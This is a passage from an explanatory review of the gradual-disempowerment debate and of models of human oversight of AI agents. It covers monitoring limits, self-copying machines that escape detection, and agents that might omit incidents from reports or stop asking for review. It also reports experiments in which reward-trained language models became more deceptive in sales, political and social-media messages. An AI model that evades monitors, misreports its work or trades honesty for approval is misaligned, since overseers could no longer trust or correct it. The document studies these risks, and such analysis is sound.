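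This need not hurt anyone as long as producers can make more of whatever people want, but nobody can make more land. If both groups spend the same fraction of their money on it, each gets land in proportion to its total spending, so people end up with less than half of what they had, even though their incomes have risen. They own better televisions but live in smaller houses. Energy could become scarce in a similar way, at least until somebody built enough power stations. In *Position* (2025), the conference version of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people need a substantial part of the world's resources to live well, which is why they think permanent disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction.

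Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's forum post sharing the paper, questioned whether a relative decline is bad at all, since the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and few people consider that a tragedy. His point has some force against the view that a shrinking share is a harm in itself. But the aristocrats lost influence mainly to other people. Whether losing influence to AI systems would be equally welcome depends on what those systems would do with it and whether their interests count morally, and the economic argument can't settle either question.

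### Who would own the machines?

The numbers above are based on the assumption that money spent by AI-run companies is lost to people. Critics dispute this because companies have human shareholders.

Davidson develops this into the main economic objection, which assumes that human wages disappear. If agents earn nothing, all income goes to whoever owns the computers and factories, which means people. If agents do earn wages, owners can run more copies, so competition should push those wages down to roughly the cost of the computing power, leaving the agents nothing to save. If agents earn more than that, a government can take more than half of their earnings in tax. Davidson concludes that a few people would become extremely powerful, not that people as a whole would lose control.

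Kulveit replied in the discussion under Davidson's notes that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. The British tax office still collects revenue in the King's name. Medieval kings had a large say in taxation and could spend the revenue, but today the King has almost no control over either. People might likewise own the economy on paper while having very little influence over it.

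Another participant objected that English kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, and after the French Revolution the remaining monarchs could see what might happen to them if they resisted. That history resembles a takeover by force more than a gradual drift. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't refute the general point that people can keep legal title to something while losing actual influence over it.

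Davidson also asked why any of this would make property less secure than it is now, since property already depends entirely on the state. Someone writing on Kulveit's behalf answered that wages limit the damage from losing property. A worker who loses her savings can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. If nobody earns wages, everyone is in the pensioner's position, and one confiscation or bad law could leave them with nothing. The same person added that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so owning shares might not give ordinary people a stake in the companies that grew fastest. But a third participant noted that agents face at least the same restrictions, so this would shift wealth from everyone else to well-connected humans.

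Davidson's argument is stronger on the evidence so far. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect most people to lose economic power, but much weaker reasons to expect the last few thousand owners to lose it too. The distinction may not matter much to a family with no shares, but it affects whether the loss can be reversed, because a small group of powerful people could still choose to share what they have.

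Davidson sketches one way to prevent the problem. The state would tax AI income, give everyone a sum from the proceeds, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. After that, people's incomes wouldn't depend on a new government decision every year. But the plan relies on the state to collect the tax, and one respondent warned that AI-run businesses could make this hard by blurring the line between what they consume and what they invest.

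### Would obedient agents warn their owners?

The most direct challenge to the central claim is that owners of obedient, highly capable agents can ask them how much influence they will keep if current trends continue. A shareholder who is told they will have no say in the company in fifteen years has a strong selfish reason to vote for a different course. Critics who made this argument in the forum discussions added that owners don't need to cooperate, because each only has to protect their own power, and some will.

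Kulveit and colleagues have several replies. One is that good advice doesn't free companies from competitive pressure. Suppose each of the ten appliance makers earns $10 million a year if all of them keep human buyers. A company that drops its buyers while the rest keep theirs earns $12 million, and one that keeps them while the rest drop theirs earns $7 million. If all ten drop them, each earns $9.5 million. An honest agent will tell every owner that dropping the buyers will earn them more, whatever the others do. The owners all follow this advice, so they each end up slightly poorer and no person understands the industry any more.

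Davidson answers that such games usually repeat, and that repetition makes cooperation possible. Let $\delta$ be the weight an owner gives to next year's profit compared with this year's, and suppose that once one company cheats, the others drop their buyers for good. Keeping the agreement then pays if

$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 12 + \frac{9.5\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{12-10}{12-9.5} = 0.8.$$

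Most investors are more patient than that. But if the others take three years to discover the cheating, the threshold rises to about 0.93, and the agreement becomes much more fragile. Competition law might also forbid companies from making such a deal among themselves, in which case a government would have to impose it.

Davidson expects coordination to be fairly easy where it matters most, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and their agents could help them negotiate. But the same notes include a good reason to doubt this. Before trusting a promise about another country's AI, a government would want its own AI to inspect the other system's code and training data. The other country would refuse, fearing that the inspector might pass on its secrets, so neither side can check the other's system until someone has checked the inspector. A co-author of the original paper said that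 people may be fine if coordination is easy, but that if it's hard they may lose influence even though they see it coming.

Another reply is that the agents may not obey the people nominally in charge. Companies and ministries will deploy most of them, and Kulveit expects these agents to serve the institution instead. Kulveit argues that an AI serving the American state as a whole would leave officials to rubber-stamp its work, while one serving the president personally would turn the republic into a dictatorship, which other people would fight. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Kulveit thinks they have less freedom than it appears, because chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time serving organisations they can't easily redirect. One author imagined asking a government-approved assistant how to stop this loss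 of influence. The assistant politely confirms the problem, explains that it can't lawfully help with anything that might destabilise the government, and offers some mental health advice.

People also ignore advice. Political leaders already appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. The researcher Steven Byrnes calls this the conservation of wisdom, meaning that an AI that gives people what they want won't make them want wiser things. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the other side, adds that truthful agents might be hard to buy. Customers like flattery, and a developer has little reason to sell an assistant that tells people the developer's products are bad for them. But agents have to be accurate wherever somebody can check, and that accuracy may carry over to the rest of what they tell people. Employees at AI companies would also want honest answers for their own use.

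Part of the dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit thinks the argument holds if the word means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but accepts that it fails if the word means that the AI does what humanity would want after long reflection. Davidson understood the distinction but, even under the weaker meaning, worried much less about gradual loss of influence than about power-seeking AI. Davidson conceded that all of humanity could lose power even with technical alignment solved, but guessed that this was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One of the authors thought this was the wrong standard, since a risk can be smaller than another and still deserve attention.

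Obedient agents probably protect people from a loss that nobody sees coming. They give much less protection against a loss that people see clearly and each have a reason to accept, because they would carry out the bargain people chose. One author described that bargain as being rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting the AI take over.

### From the economy to politics and culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position* that companies which profit from replacing people will use some of the profit to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people and earn more. This could make it harder for people to use the state to protect their economic position. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to resist the companies on its citizens' behalf.

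Culture is harder to reason about. Davidson expects people to keep control of it as long as they have the money, because producers will make what customers want. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what customers want, and gives the example of people in India and Pakistan with hardly any money whose anonymous accounts influence political debate on the American right. A participant in the discussion was more hopeful, saying that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who argued against its privileges, because witty writers were scarce. If AI made witty writing plentiful, people could have equally entertaining content that took their side.

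Davidson also points out that if the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another, and all three serve people reasonably well today, they might just as easily keep each other working in people's interests. For example, a prosperous public can elect governments that protect its prosperity. The argument therefore depends on competition being strong enough to overcome this effect, which nobody has measured.

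### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises the argument from a social science perspective. Positive feedback strengthens a change, while negative feedback works against it, as a thermostat does. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues build their scenario entirely from positive feedback. In that scenario, AI spreads and people lose influence, which helps AI spread further while the public mostly watches.

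History suggests that workers would resist being replaced by AI agents. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the union of American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the weavers were. People whose jobs depend on AI companies could form one political bloc, and people who have lost their jobs could form another to oppose it. If the two fought, the country would not drift smoothly towards less human influence.

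Jedlička also doubts that every region would follow the same path. The European Union regulates more strictly and has stronger protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies deploy AI, and the United States has mostly left things to the market. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss, but if one large region kept people in its factories and offices, it would also keep the skills that the others had lost. However, rivalry between regions is one of the forces that push each to automate faster.

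Jedlička also argues that if enough people expect a technological upheaval, the expectation alone may change laws, investment and careers before the technology arrives. Jedlička's term for this is a social singularity. A warning about gradual disempowerment could therefore help prevent it. The warning has already reached mainstream American media, where CBS News ran *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* in October 2026.

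All of this makes a smooth decline less likely, but it's weaker evidence that people would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers of the 1810s and 1830s had little lasting direct effect. A failed revolt can also entrench the order it attacks. The screenwriters could strike because studios needed them to write scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of need would disappear. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, when most people have lost little and have the least reason to resist. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and doesn't offer a way to predict when it would.

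### The missing steps to permanent loss

Several readers found the early steps convincing but got lost later. One asked for a simple story, even a caricature, that ends with AI systems in charge rather than rich shareholders or a dictator. The reader named three conditions that would prevent such an ending: AI systems don't lie egregiously to the people who build them, nobody gives them strong property rights before they are trustworthy, and there is no all-out global war. An author largely agreed that these conditions might hold but thought people could still lose much of their influence. Much of the harm would come from many companies doing the same slightly bad thing, and a chief executive who stops it in one company doesn't stop it in the others. This explains how things could get worse, but not why they couldn't get better again.

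Davidson tried to supply the missing story of how people would lose influence. In this scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their agents don't seek power, but they spend part of their effort on things of no value to anybody. People who tolerate this get ahead of people who don't, and gradually come to justify it by believing that AI systems deserve a share or that what happens in twenty years isn't their concern. Those who object use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks. Eventually people need agents to compete at all, and the agents give their owners a tiny benefit while more than 99% of the resources go elsewhere.

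Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected but still thought it unlikely. It also depends on agents being slightly misaligned, which may not last. Like Shulman, Davidson argues that people could use fairly trustworthy agents to build more trustworthy ones. If the agents sabotaged this work, the danger would be the more familiar one of power-seeking AI. A gradual loss of influence over decades requires agents to stay between these two cases. They might, if alignment gets harder as agents become more capable, but this is mostly an assumption.

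Davidson concludes that because the process would be gradual, people can wait, learn from its early stages and respond with much better tools than they have today. That would be sound advice for the ten appliance makers during the first two stages, when they still employ buyers who know the trade. After that, every year of waiting makes it more expensive to bring those buyers back.

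## Mathematical models of AI economies and of limited human review

Kulveit and colleagues argue in words that an economy may stop serving people once it no longer depends on them. Several mathematical models make parts of that argument precise. The models make it easier to see which assumption a conclusion depends on and to work out what changes without it, but they can't predict what will happen.

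### AI that makes either goods or more AI

In the bleakest of these models, people end up consuming nothing, even though they own every company and can unplug any machine. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents the model, which combines a standard model of competitive markets with the mathematics of evolution. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises it in a survey of open questions for economists.

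Their economy runs on machines and electricity. With $H$ machines and $E$ units of electricity it produces $F(H,E)$ units of output, which can become consumer goods $C$ or new machines $H'$:

$$C + H' = F(H,E)$$

Machines last for one period, so a steady economy with $H$ machines must use $H$ units of output each period to replace them. Since the electricity supply is fixed at 1, people consume most when $F(H,1)-H$ is largest, which happens when one more machine would add exactly one unit of output.

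An economy can produce more while people consume less. Suppose output is $F = 4HE/(H+E)$. With one machine, the economy produces 2 units. One replaces the machine and people consume the other, which is the most they can get. With three machines, output is 50% higher, at 3 units, but all 3 go to replacing the machines, so people consume nothing.

In the model, each machine runs a program that splits its output between new machines and goods. The first $h$ units become machines and the rest become goods, and each machine copies its program to every machine it makes. The best program has $h=1$, because each machine then replaces itself exactly once. If a copying error creates a few machines with $h=1.2$, whether they spread depends on what buyers can see.

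If buyers can read a machine's program exactly, they can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. In the example, a company that ran such a machine at full power would pay 1 for electricity and get 0.8 units of goods and 1.2 machines that nobody wants. It would lose money, so it switches the machine off. But if buyers pay the same price for every machine despite being able to tell them apart, the faulty ones still spread.

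If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others, and their number grows by 20% every generation. At that rate, there would be a million times as many after 76 generations.

The main result concerns the case in between. Buyers see how many copies a machine made, plus some random error between $-a$ and $a$. Ely and Szentes prove that however small this error is, the good outcome is unstable, and the only stable outcome is the one in which machines make nothing but machines. Let $G$ be the cumulative distribution of the error, so that a machine making $h$ copies produces a believable reading with probability $G(1+a-h)$. Even if people scrap every copy made by a machine with an unbelievable reading, the faulty machines multiply in each generation by

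$$h\,G(1+a-h).$$

This equals 1 at $h=1$, and its slope there is also 1, because the probability of an error close to the maximum $a$ is almost zero. A machine that copies itself very slightly too much therefore spreads, since halving the excess halves its advantage but cuts its risk of discovery by more than half.

The theorem gives the direction of change but not its speed. If the error has a triangular distribution with $a=0.1$, the most successful faulty machine makes about 1% too many copies, is detected 0.5% of the time, and grows by about 0.5% per generation. It needs roughly 2,800 generations to multiply a millionfold, or about 276,000 generations if people measure ten times as precisely. Good monitoring could therefore slow the growth enough to make the problem irrelevant in practice, though the problem would remain possible.

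Buyers in the model also pay full price after any reading that a sound machine could have produced, however unlikely. In the same example, an inspector could scrap the copies of every machine with a reading above 1.09. This would lose about one sound machine in 200, but it would prevent any machine that copied itself too much from outgrowing the standard one. So the catastrophe requires both imperfect monitoring and people who tolerate every borderline case.

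It also requires that nobody repairs or replaces the software, and that the owners of the electricity keep supplying it even after its price has fallen to zero. Most importantly, machines have to pass on their own software. Today a developer chooses which model runs on a new chip, regardless of what software helped design the chip. The closest real equivalent might be a purchasing agent that favours suppliers who use more copies of the same agent. A company could check its own records for this pattern.

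Hadfield and Koh describe a milder way AI could distort an economy, in which agents that shop for people misjudge what their owners want. Prices stay accurate if each shopper is small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If 10,000 agents each misjudge what their owner wants by a typical 10% in random directions, total demand is off by about 0.1%. But if they all run the same model and it overrates one brand by 5%, demand for that brand is off by 5% however many agents there are. Much of the mathematics of human review depends on a similar assumption of independence.

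### Varied people and identical copies

People do much better in another model that Koh worked on. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines when teams of people can compete with AI that is more competent than any one member.

Their main example has fourteen workers. Six coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 for both but are very good at helping others work together. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$:

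$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar y_1 + 1/\bar y_2}$$

A low score in one skill pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, so a coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. The paper calls this gain from combining different people "mosaic intelligence".

An AI that scores 3 for both skills would outperform any individual worker, but its copies are identical, so a team of them would still have a competence of 3. If the copies coordinate as well as the coders and writers do, the best human teams produce 13.8 units per member and the best AI teams produce 8.3.

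Coordination sets the size of the teams. In a firm with $m$ members and average coordination $\bar y_*$, output per member is

$$\frac{F}{m} = L\; e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)}\,(1+m)^{\bar y_*-1}.$$

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off quickly. The last term is the loss from keeping everyone informed. With coordination at 0.75, the value for coders and writers, output per member is highest with six members. If coordination rises above 1, a bigger firm always produces more per member. In a large enough market, a single AI company then produces nearly everything, though Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity to prevent this in practice.

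People can lose income well before that. When the AI merely matches the average worker, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but the coders' and writers' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, in units where running one AI copy costs 1, because cheap AI output lowers prices. Jobs can also disappear suddenly. In a version where people have better alternatives to working, the AI's coordination gradually improves from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until it reaches about 0.85, and then all twelve lose them because all-AI companies have become cheaper than all-human ones. Steady employment figures are therefore weak evidence that people will keep their jobs, although jobs tend to disappear more gradually when people and AI work in the same firms.

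It is unclear how close real agents are to the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and an estimate by OpenAI's Noam Brown that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. They also count the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a coordination failure, because the agents drifted from their assigned tasks. But about 700 agents took part together, which looks more like a failure of control than an inability to cooperate.

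The outcome differs so much from the model of self-copying machines for two reasons. First, there is only one type of AI, so teams of varied people outperform it. If companies could rent one AI with the coders' skills and another with the writers', teams of AI would also reach a competence of 5, and companies could make as many of them as they liked. Second, companies know exactly what the AI can do, rent it at a fixed cost and sell everything it makes to consumers. None of its output goes into making more AI, so a program that copies itself too much cannot spread. Because of this assumption, wages fall but people keep consuming, whereas consumption falls to zero in the model of self-copying machines.

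People might also trade very little with very powerful AI. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models money circulating between two parties. Suppose a village gets satisfaction $a$ from each dollar it spends at home and $b$ from each dollar it spends with an AI company, and the company spends all its money in the village. If the village buys everything at home, it ends up holding all the money and gets $a$ per period for each dollar in circulation. If it buys everything from the company, it holds only half the money at any time and gets $b/2$. Buying from the company is therefore better only if its goods give more than twice as much satisfaction per dollar ($b > 2a$).

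With three or more parties, Cai and colleagues find stable outcomes in which far more capable AI contributes nothing to everyone else. The traders in their model never change how they divide their spending, and they care only about the long-run average. Real shoppers rarely consider whether the money they spend will return to them. The village also has to keep its ability to produce things for itself. If its toolmakers retire without successors, $a$ falls, and the AI company passes the threshold without having improved.

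### What twenty reviewers can catch

Suppose 1,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour, and 20 reviewers each check 60 an hour. The reviewers check 1,200 of 60,000 actions, or 2%. If they choose at random and recognise every fault they see, the probability that they catch a fault at least once when it occurs in $n$ actions is

$$P = 1-(1-c)^n, \qquad c = \frac{20\times 60}{1000\times 60} = 0.02.$$

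If reviewers check a random 2% of actions, they have a $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, chance of catching a fault at least once when it is repeated in 100 actions, but only a 2% chance of catching a single irreversible error. Random checks are therefore quite good at finding faults that many copies share, and nearly useless against rare disasters. Even with a shared fault, reviewers see on average only one bad action in 50, so dozens may have gone through before they find it.

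If the company doubles its agents and keeps the same reviewers, the reviewers can check only 1% of actions. The chance of catching the repeated fault falls to 63%, and the chance of catching the single error falls to 1%. Suppose one action in 10,000 is an irreversible error. Doubling the agents raises the number of these errors from six to twelve an hour, but the reviewers still catch only about one every eight hours, so six more get through each hour.

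Directing checks at risky actions helps much more than hiring a few extra reviewers. Suppose a filter marks 5% of actions as risky, and these include 80% of the irreversible errors. Twenty reviewers can check 1,200 of the 3,000 marked actions, or 40%, so they catch $0.8\times 0.4 = 32\%$ of the irreversible errors. But they no longer check unmarked actions, so a fault that the filter misses can recur any number of times without anyone seeing it. Reserving a tenth of the checks for randomly chosen unmarked actions restores some protection.

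| Arrangement | Single irreversible error caught | Unmarked fault, repeated 100 times, caught at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, random checks | 2% | 87% |
| 2,000 agents, random checks | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 agents, all checks on marked actions | 32% | 0% |
| 1,000 agents, 90% on marked and 10% on unmarked actions | 29% | 19% |
| 2,000 agents, all checks on marked actions | 16% | 0% |

These figures are optimistic. The agent must wait for a reviewer to check an irreversible action before taking it. The reviewers also have to recognise the fault. If there is a 30% chance that none of them would recognise a certain kind of fault, repeating the review cannot raise the chance of catching it above 70%. The filter's accuracy may not last either. If the agents learn which actions it marks and shift their mistakes elsewhere, so that it marks only 20% of irreversible errors instead of 80%,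 the reviewers catch 8% of these errors instead of 32%.

### Corrections that hide a weak agent

Reviewers who miss some faults need to check more work to reach the same standard. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how much more. Let $\sigma$ be the share of an agent's work that is right before anyone corrects it, $c$ now the share of errors that a reviewer catches in the work they look at, and $K/N$ the share of work they look at. The share that is right after review is $\sigma + (1-\sigma)\,c\,K/N$. To reach a target $p$, the company needs

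$$\frac{K}{N} \ge \frac{p-\sigma}{(1-\sigma)\,c}.$$

If an agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors they look at, and the company wants 80% of the work to be correct, reviewers have to check at least 85% of it. If the required share is above 100%, no amount of checking is enough, and the company needs a better agent or better reviewers. Twenty reviewers covering 2% of actions would raise the same agent's result from 55% to only 55.6%, so the quality of the work would depend almost entirely on the agent.

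Good reviewers can also make people overestimate an agent. Azevedo calls this masking, and measures it by dividing the success rate after correction by the rate before it. In a reconstructed software project, the reviewing stage was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after, a ratio of 1.45. A manager who sees only the 90% might decide that the agent hardly needs checking and move the reviewers to other work. Quality would then fall towards 62%. In Azevedo's simulations, managers who relied on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. Oversight could plausibly erode this way through a series of reasonable decisions, but recording results before correction as well as after is an easy remedy.

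The paper also estimates how long a system can run before people have to step in. If $C$ is the best quality the system can reach, $\lambda H$ the quality it loses because the workflow is complicated, and $\mu$ the rate at which quality declines, the expected time is

$$T = \frac{C-p-\lambda H}{\mu}.$$

For the software project with a target of 75%, the formula gives $(0.86-0.75-0.046)/0.012$, or about 5.3 time periods. The margin is only 6.4 percentage points, so a small change in the agent or the work could use it up quickly. In simulations, the formula overestimated the time by about 20%.

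Azevedo recommends correcting errors early in a chain of agents, because later agents build on those errors. Checking an agent that supplies several others protects all of them. In the model, each result is simply right or wrong, so a misspelt label counts the same as a payment to the wrong account. Reviewers who followed the model literally would not focus on the rare irreversible actions that matter most in the calculation for the 1,000 agents.

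Its other simplifications mostly make oversight look easier. It assumes that agents fail independently except where one uses another's output, that reviewers always catch the same share of errors, and that agents never adapt to the review. Azevedo acknowledges that these are serious limits. The tests used simulations built on the same assumptions, so they show that the formulas are consistent but not that real companies behave this way.

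### Agents that choose when to ask

Reviewers would need to check far less if agents asked for help at the right moments. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when agents would ask. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, while the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees, so if the agent acts alone, its action goes ahead even if the person is watching.

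Their main theorem covers a special class of situations in which the interests of the agent and the person are linked. The long-run value of the game to each of them is

$$V^{\text{agent}} = \Phi + U^{\text{agent}}, \qquad V^{\text{person}} = \Phi + U^{\text{person}}.$$

$\Phi$ is a shared score. The agent's behaviour doesn't affect $U^{\text{agent}}$, so if the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, $\Phi$ must have risen. The theorem also assumes that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked, so $U^{\text{person}}$ doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. Therefore, a step towards independence that benefits the agent can't harm the person.

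The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give the agent and the human overseer the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. But this makes the theorem nearly trivial, because whatever is good for one is then good for the other. Building an agent with such a reward is difficult. An agent that a company judges by quarterly purchasing costs doesn't have one, unless somebody can specify in advance which orders are unsafe and build a penalty for them into its reward.

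Even a small difference between the person's and the agent's rewards can let the person lose a lot. If each side's reward differs from a shared reward by up to $\kappa$ per step, and future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the person can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ when the agent makes a change that benefits itself. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the limit is 40. In one of the paper's experiments, the penalty for an unsafe action was 50, so a guarantee that the person loses at most 40 would still allow most of the damage from one such action.

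Even with identical rewards, the two can settle into bad habits. Take a step with a 10% risk of an unsafe action, a penalty of 50, and a cost of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The expected rewards are:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing together is by far the best combination, but doing either without the other only wastes 0.1. So if the agent never asks and the person never oversees, neither gains by changing alone. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever safety is achievable, there is a safe arrangement with the least possible oversight. They also prove that learning eventually settles, but not that it settles on that arrangement.

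This happened in the paper's experiments. In a simple grid world, where an agent had to cross a map with newly added lava, unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. The agent and its overseer intervened about half the time at first and 28% of the time by the end. In a harder test based on office-type tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones. The overseer in that test was also a language model, which learned alongside the agent and, unlike a human reviewer, could not get bored. Both sides also began by trying out asking and overseeing, whereas a company whose staff have already stopped checking would start from the case where the agent does not ask and nobody oversees it.

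### When to take back control

Errors often come in groups. A coding agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result of that edit then leads it further astray. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, build this into a model of one project that a person or an AI can run. In simplified form, the rate of new incidents at time $t$ is

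$$\lambda(t) = \mu + (1-e)\sum_{t_i<t}\phi(t-t_i).$$

Here $\mu$ is the ordinary rate of errors, each past error at time $t_i$ adds a risk $\phi$ that fades with time, and $e$ is the effort a person puts into checking. If each error causes 0.8 further errors on average, one error leads to $1/(1-0.8)=5$ in total, including the first. If checking halves that average to 0.4, the total falls to about 1.7. Preventing an early error therefore does much more good than it would if errors were independent, and when reviewers find an error, they have good reason to check the same agent's next actions.

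This pattern was tested in records of real coding agents and in a benchmark of multi-step tasks. In both, knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones. The coding sample was small, with 52 incidents in the 78 sessions used for testing, and the labels were provisional. The result also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult task can itself cause several errors.

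In a simulated project, a trained program decided how much to check and when to switch control between the AI and a person. It did better than leaving either one permanently in charge. It tended to bring the person in after a run of incidents and return control to the AI after a quiet period. When the project started under AI control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time if past incidents had half their normal effect on new ones, 46.4% at the normal strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times that strength. Someone who assumed that errors were independent could therefore badly underestimate how much human control a project needs.

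Cost mattered just as much. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of its normal level reduced the person's time in charge from 76.0% to 13.7%, although the AI had become no safer. Incidents increased and the project ended at a lower quality, but the program still recommended less human control because its calculation included the savings. A company that correctly followed such advice could steadily reduce human control just because people had become expensive compared with AI.

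Several of the model's assumptions make taking back control easier than it would be in practice. In the model, the supervisor sees every incident immediately, checking stops errors from spreading, and the AI never changes its behaviour. A real agent that kept learning from its results might discover that people step in when they see incidents, and start leaving incidents out of its reports. The program controls only how likely a handover is at any moment, so Yan and colleagues exclude emergencies that need an immediate stop.

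In the model, the person's skill also stays the same however long the AI has been in charge. But in the fully automated appliance industry described earlier, the rule might correctly call for a human takeover when nobody could still do the work.

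## Experiments in which AI is trained on broad results

Most of the mathematical models of human review assume that agents don't change their behaviour in response to feedback. Researchers can test this assumption experimentally by rewarding an AI model for an overall result, such as winning a customer, and then checking how else its behaviour has changed.

### Persuading simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch for an electronic product from its Amazon description. In the second task, it wrote a campaign statement from a real politician's biography, and in the third, it wrote a social media post from a news article. Each task had 1,024 training items and another 1,024 for testing.

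Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 customers, voters or readers with different personalities. For each one, it compared two messages, wrote down what the person thought of both, and picked one. The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product description, so they couldn't check claims about the product.

El and Zou tried two training methods. The first, rejection fine-tuning, uses broad feedback. The model writes two pitches, the audience votes, and the researchers train the model to imitate the winning pitch and the reasoning that led to it. This also reinforces any false claims in the winning pitch. The second method, text feedback, adds the audience's comments. The model still learns to imitate the winner, but also to predict what each of the 20 audience members thought of the two pitches. A comment such as "nice colours, pushy ending" contains far more information than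 a vote.

To measure deception, El and Zou gave each message and its source to a larger model, GPT-4o, and asked whether the message misrepresented the source. They also used GPT-4o to detect populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. They checked 20 verdicts by hand for each of the five measures, and agreed with 18 on each of four measures and 16 on encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

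In the main results, each gain came with a harm. Sales rose 6.3%, while deceptive marketing rose 14.0%. Vote share rose 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

Many of the falsehoods were small. The untrained model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the model praised the case's "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone, which is not in the product description. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, a death toll of "at least 78" became 80.

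### How large the increases are

The gains and the harms are different kinds of percentage. "Sales" here means how often the simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's. A tie would be 50%, and the trained model won 56.3% of the time, or 6.3 percentage points more. The 14.0% is a relative increase in a small number, since the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%:

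$$\frac{2.60-2.28}{2.28}\approx 14.0\%$$

The absolute increase is only 0.32 percentage points. If the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, about 27 were misleading instead of 23, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The 188.6% increase, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 false posts to 49, is more convincing.

Except on social media, the headline figures also pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another. The sales figures combine Llama's win rate after rejection fine-tuning with its deception rate after text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation and populism. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same run.

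| Task and model | Training | Contests won | Misleading or false messages | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Votes only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | Votes and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Sales, Qwen | Votes only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57% |
| Elections, Llama | Votes and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections, Qwen | Votes only | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22% |
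| Social media, Qwen | Votes and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | Votes and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

Two of these rows don't fit the idea of a bargain. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without becoming noticeably more popular, so its customers can't have been rewarding the deception very much. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false. Still, harm increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and measure. Several measures come from the same run, so these aren't 20 independent results, but the direction is fairly consistent. The direction was also similar for most measures when El and Zou described the audience by age, education and income instead of personality.

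It's hard to know what would happen with real customers. They return bad products, write angry reviews and sometimes sue, and El and Zou suggest that customers might punish invented claims. More capable models could deceive people either more or less, since they would be better both at selling honestly and at deceiving without being caught.

A small increase can matter at a large company. If Llama's increase of 0.32 percentage points in misleading pitches is real, a company that sends a million pitches will send 3,200 more misleading ones. Its sales figures will look slightly better, and no one will be able to tell why from the figures alone.

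### More detailed feedback from the same audience

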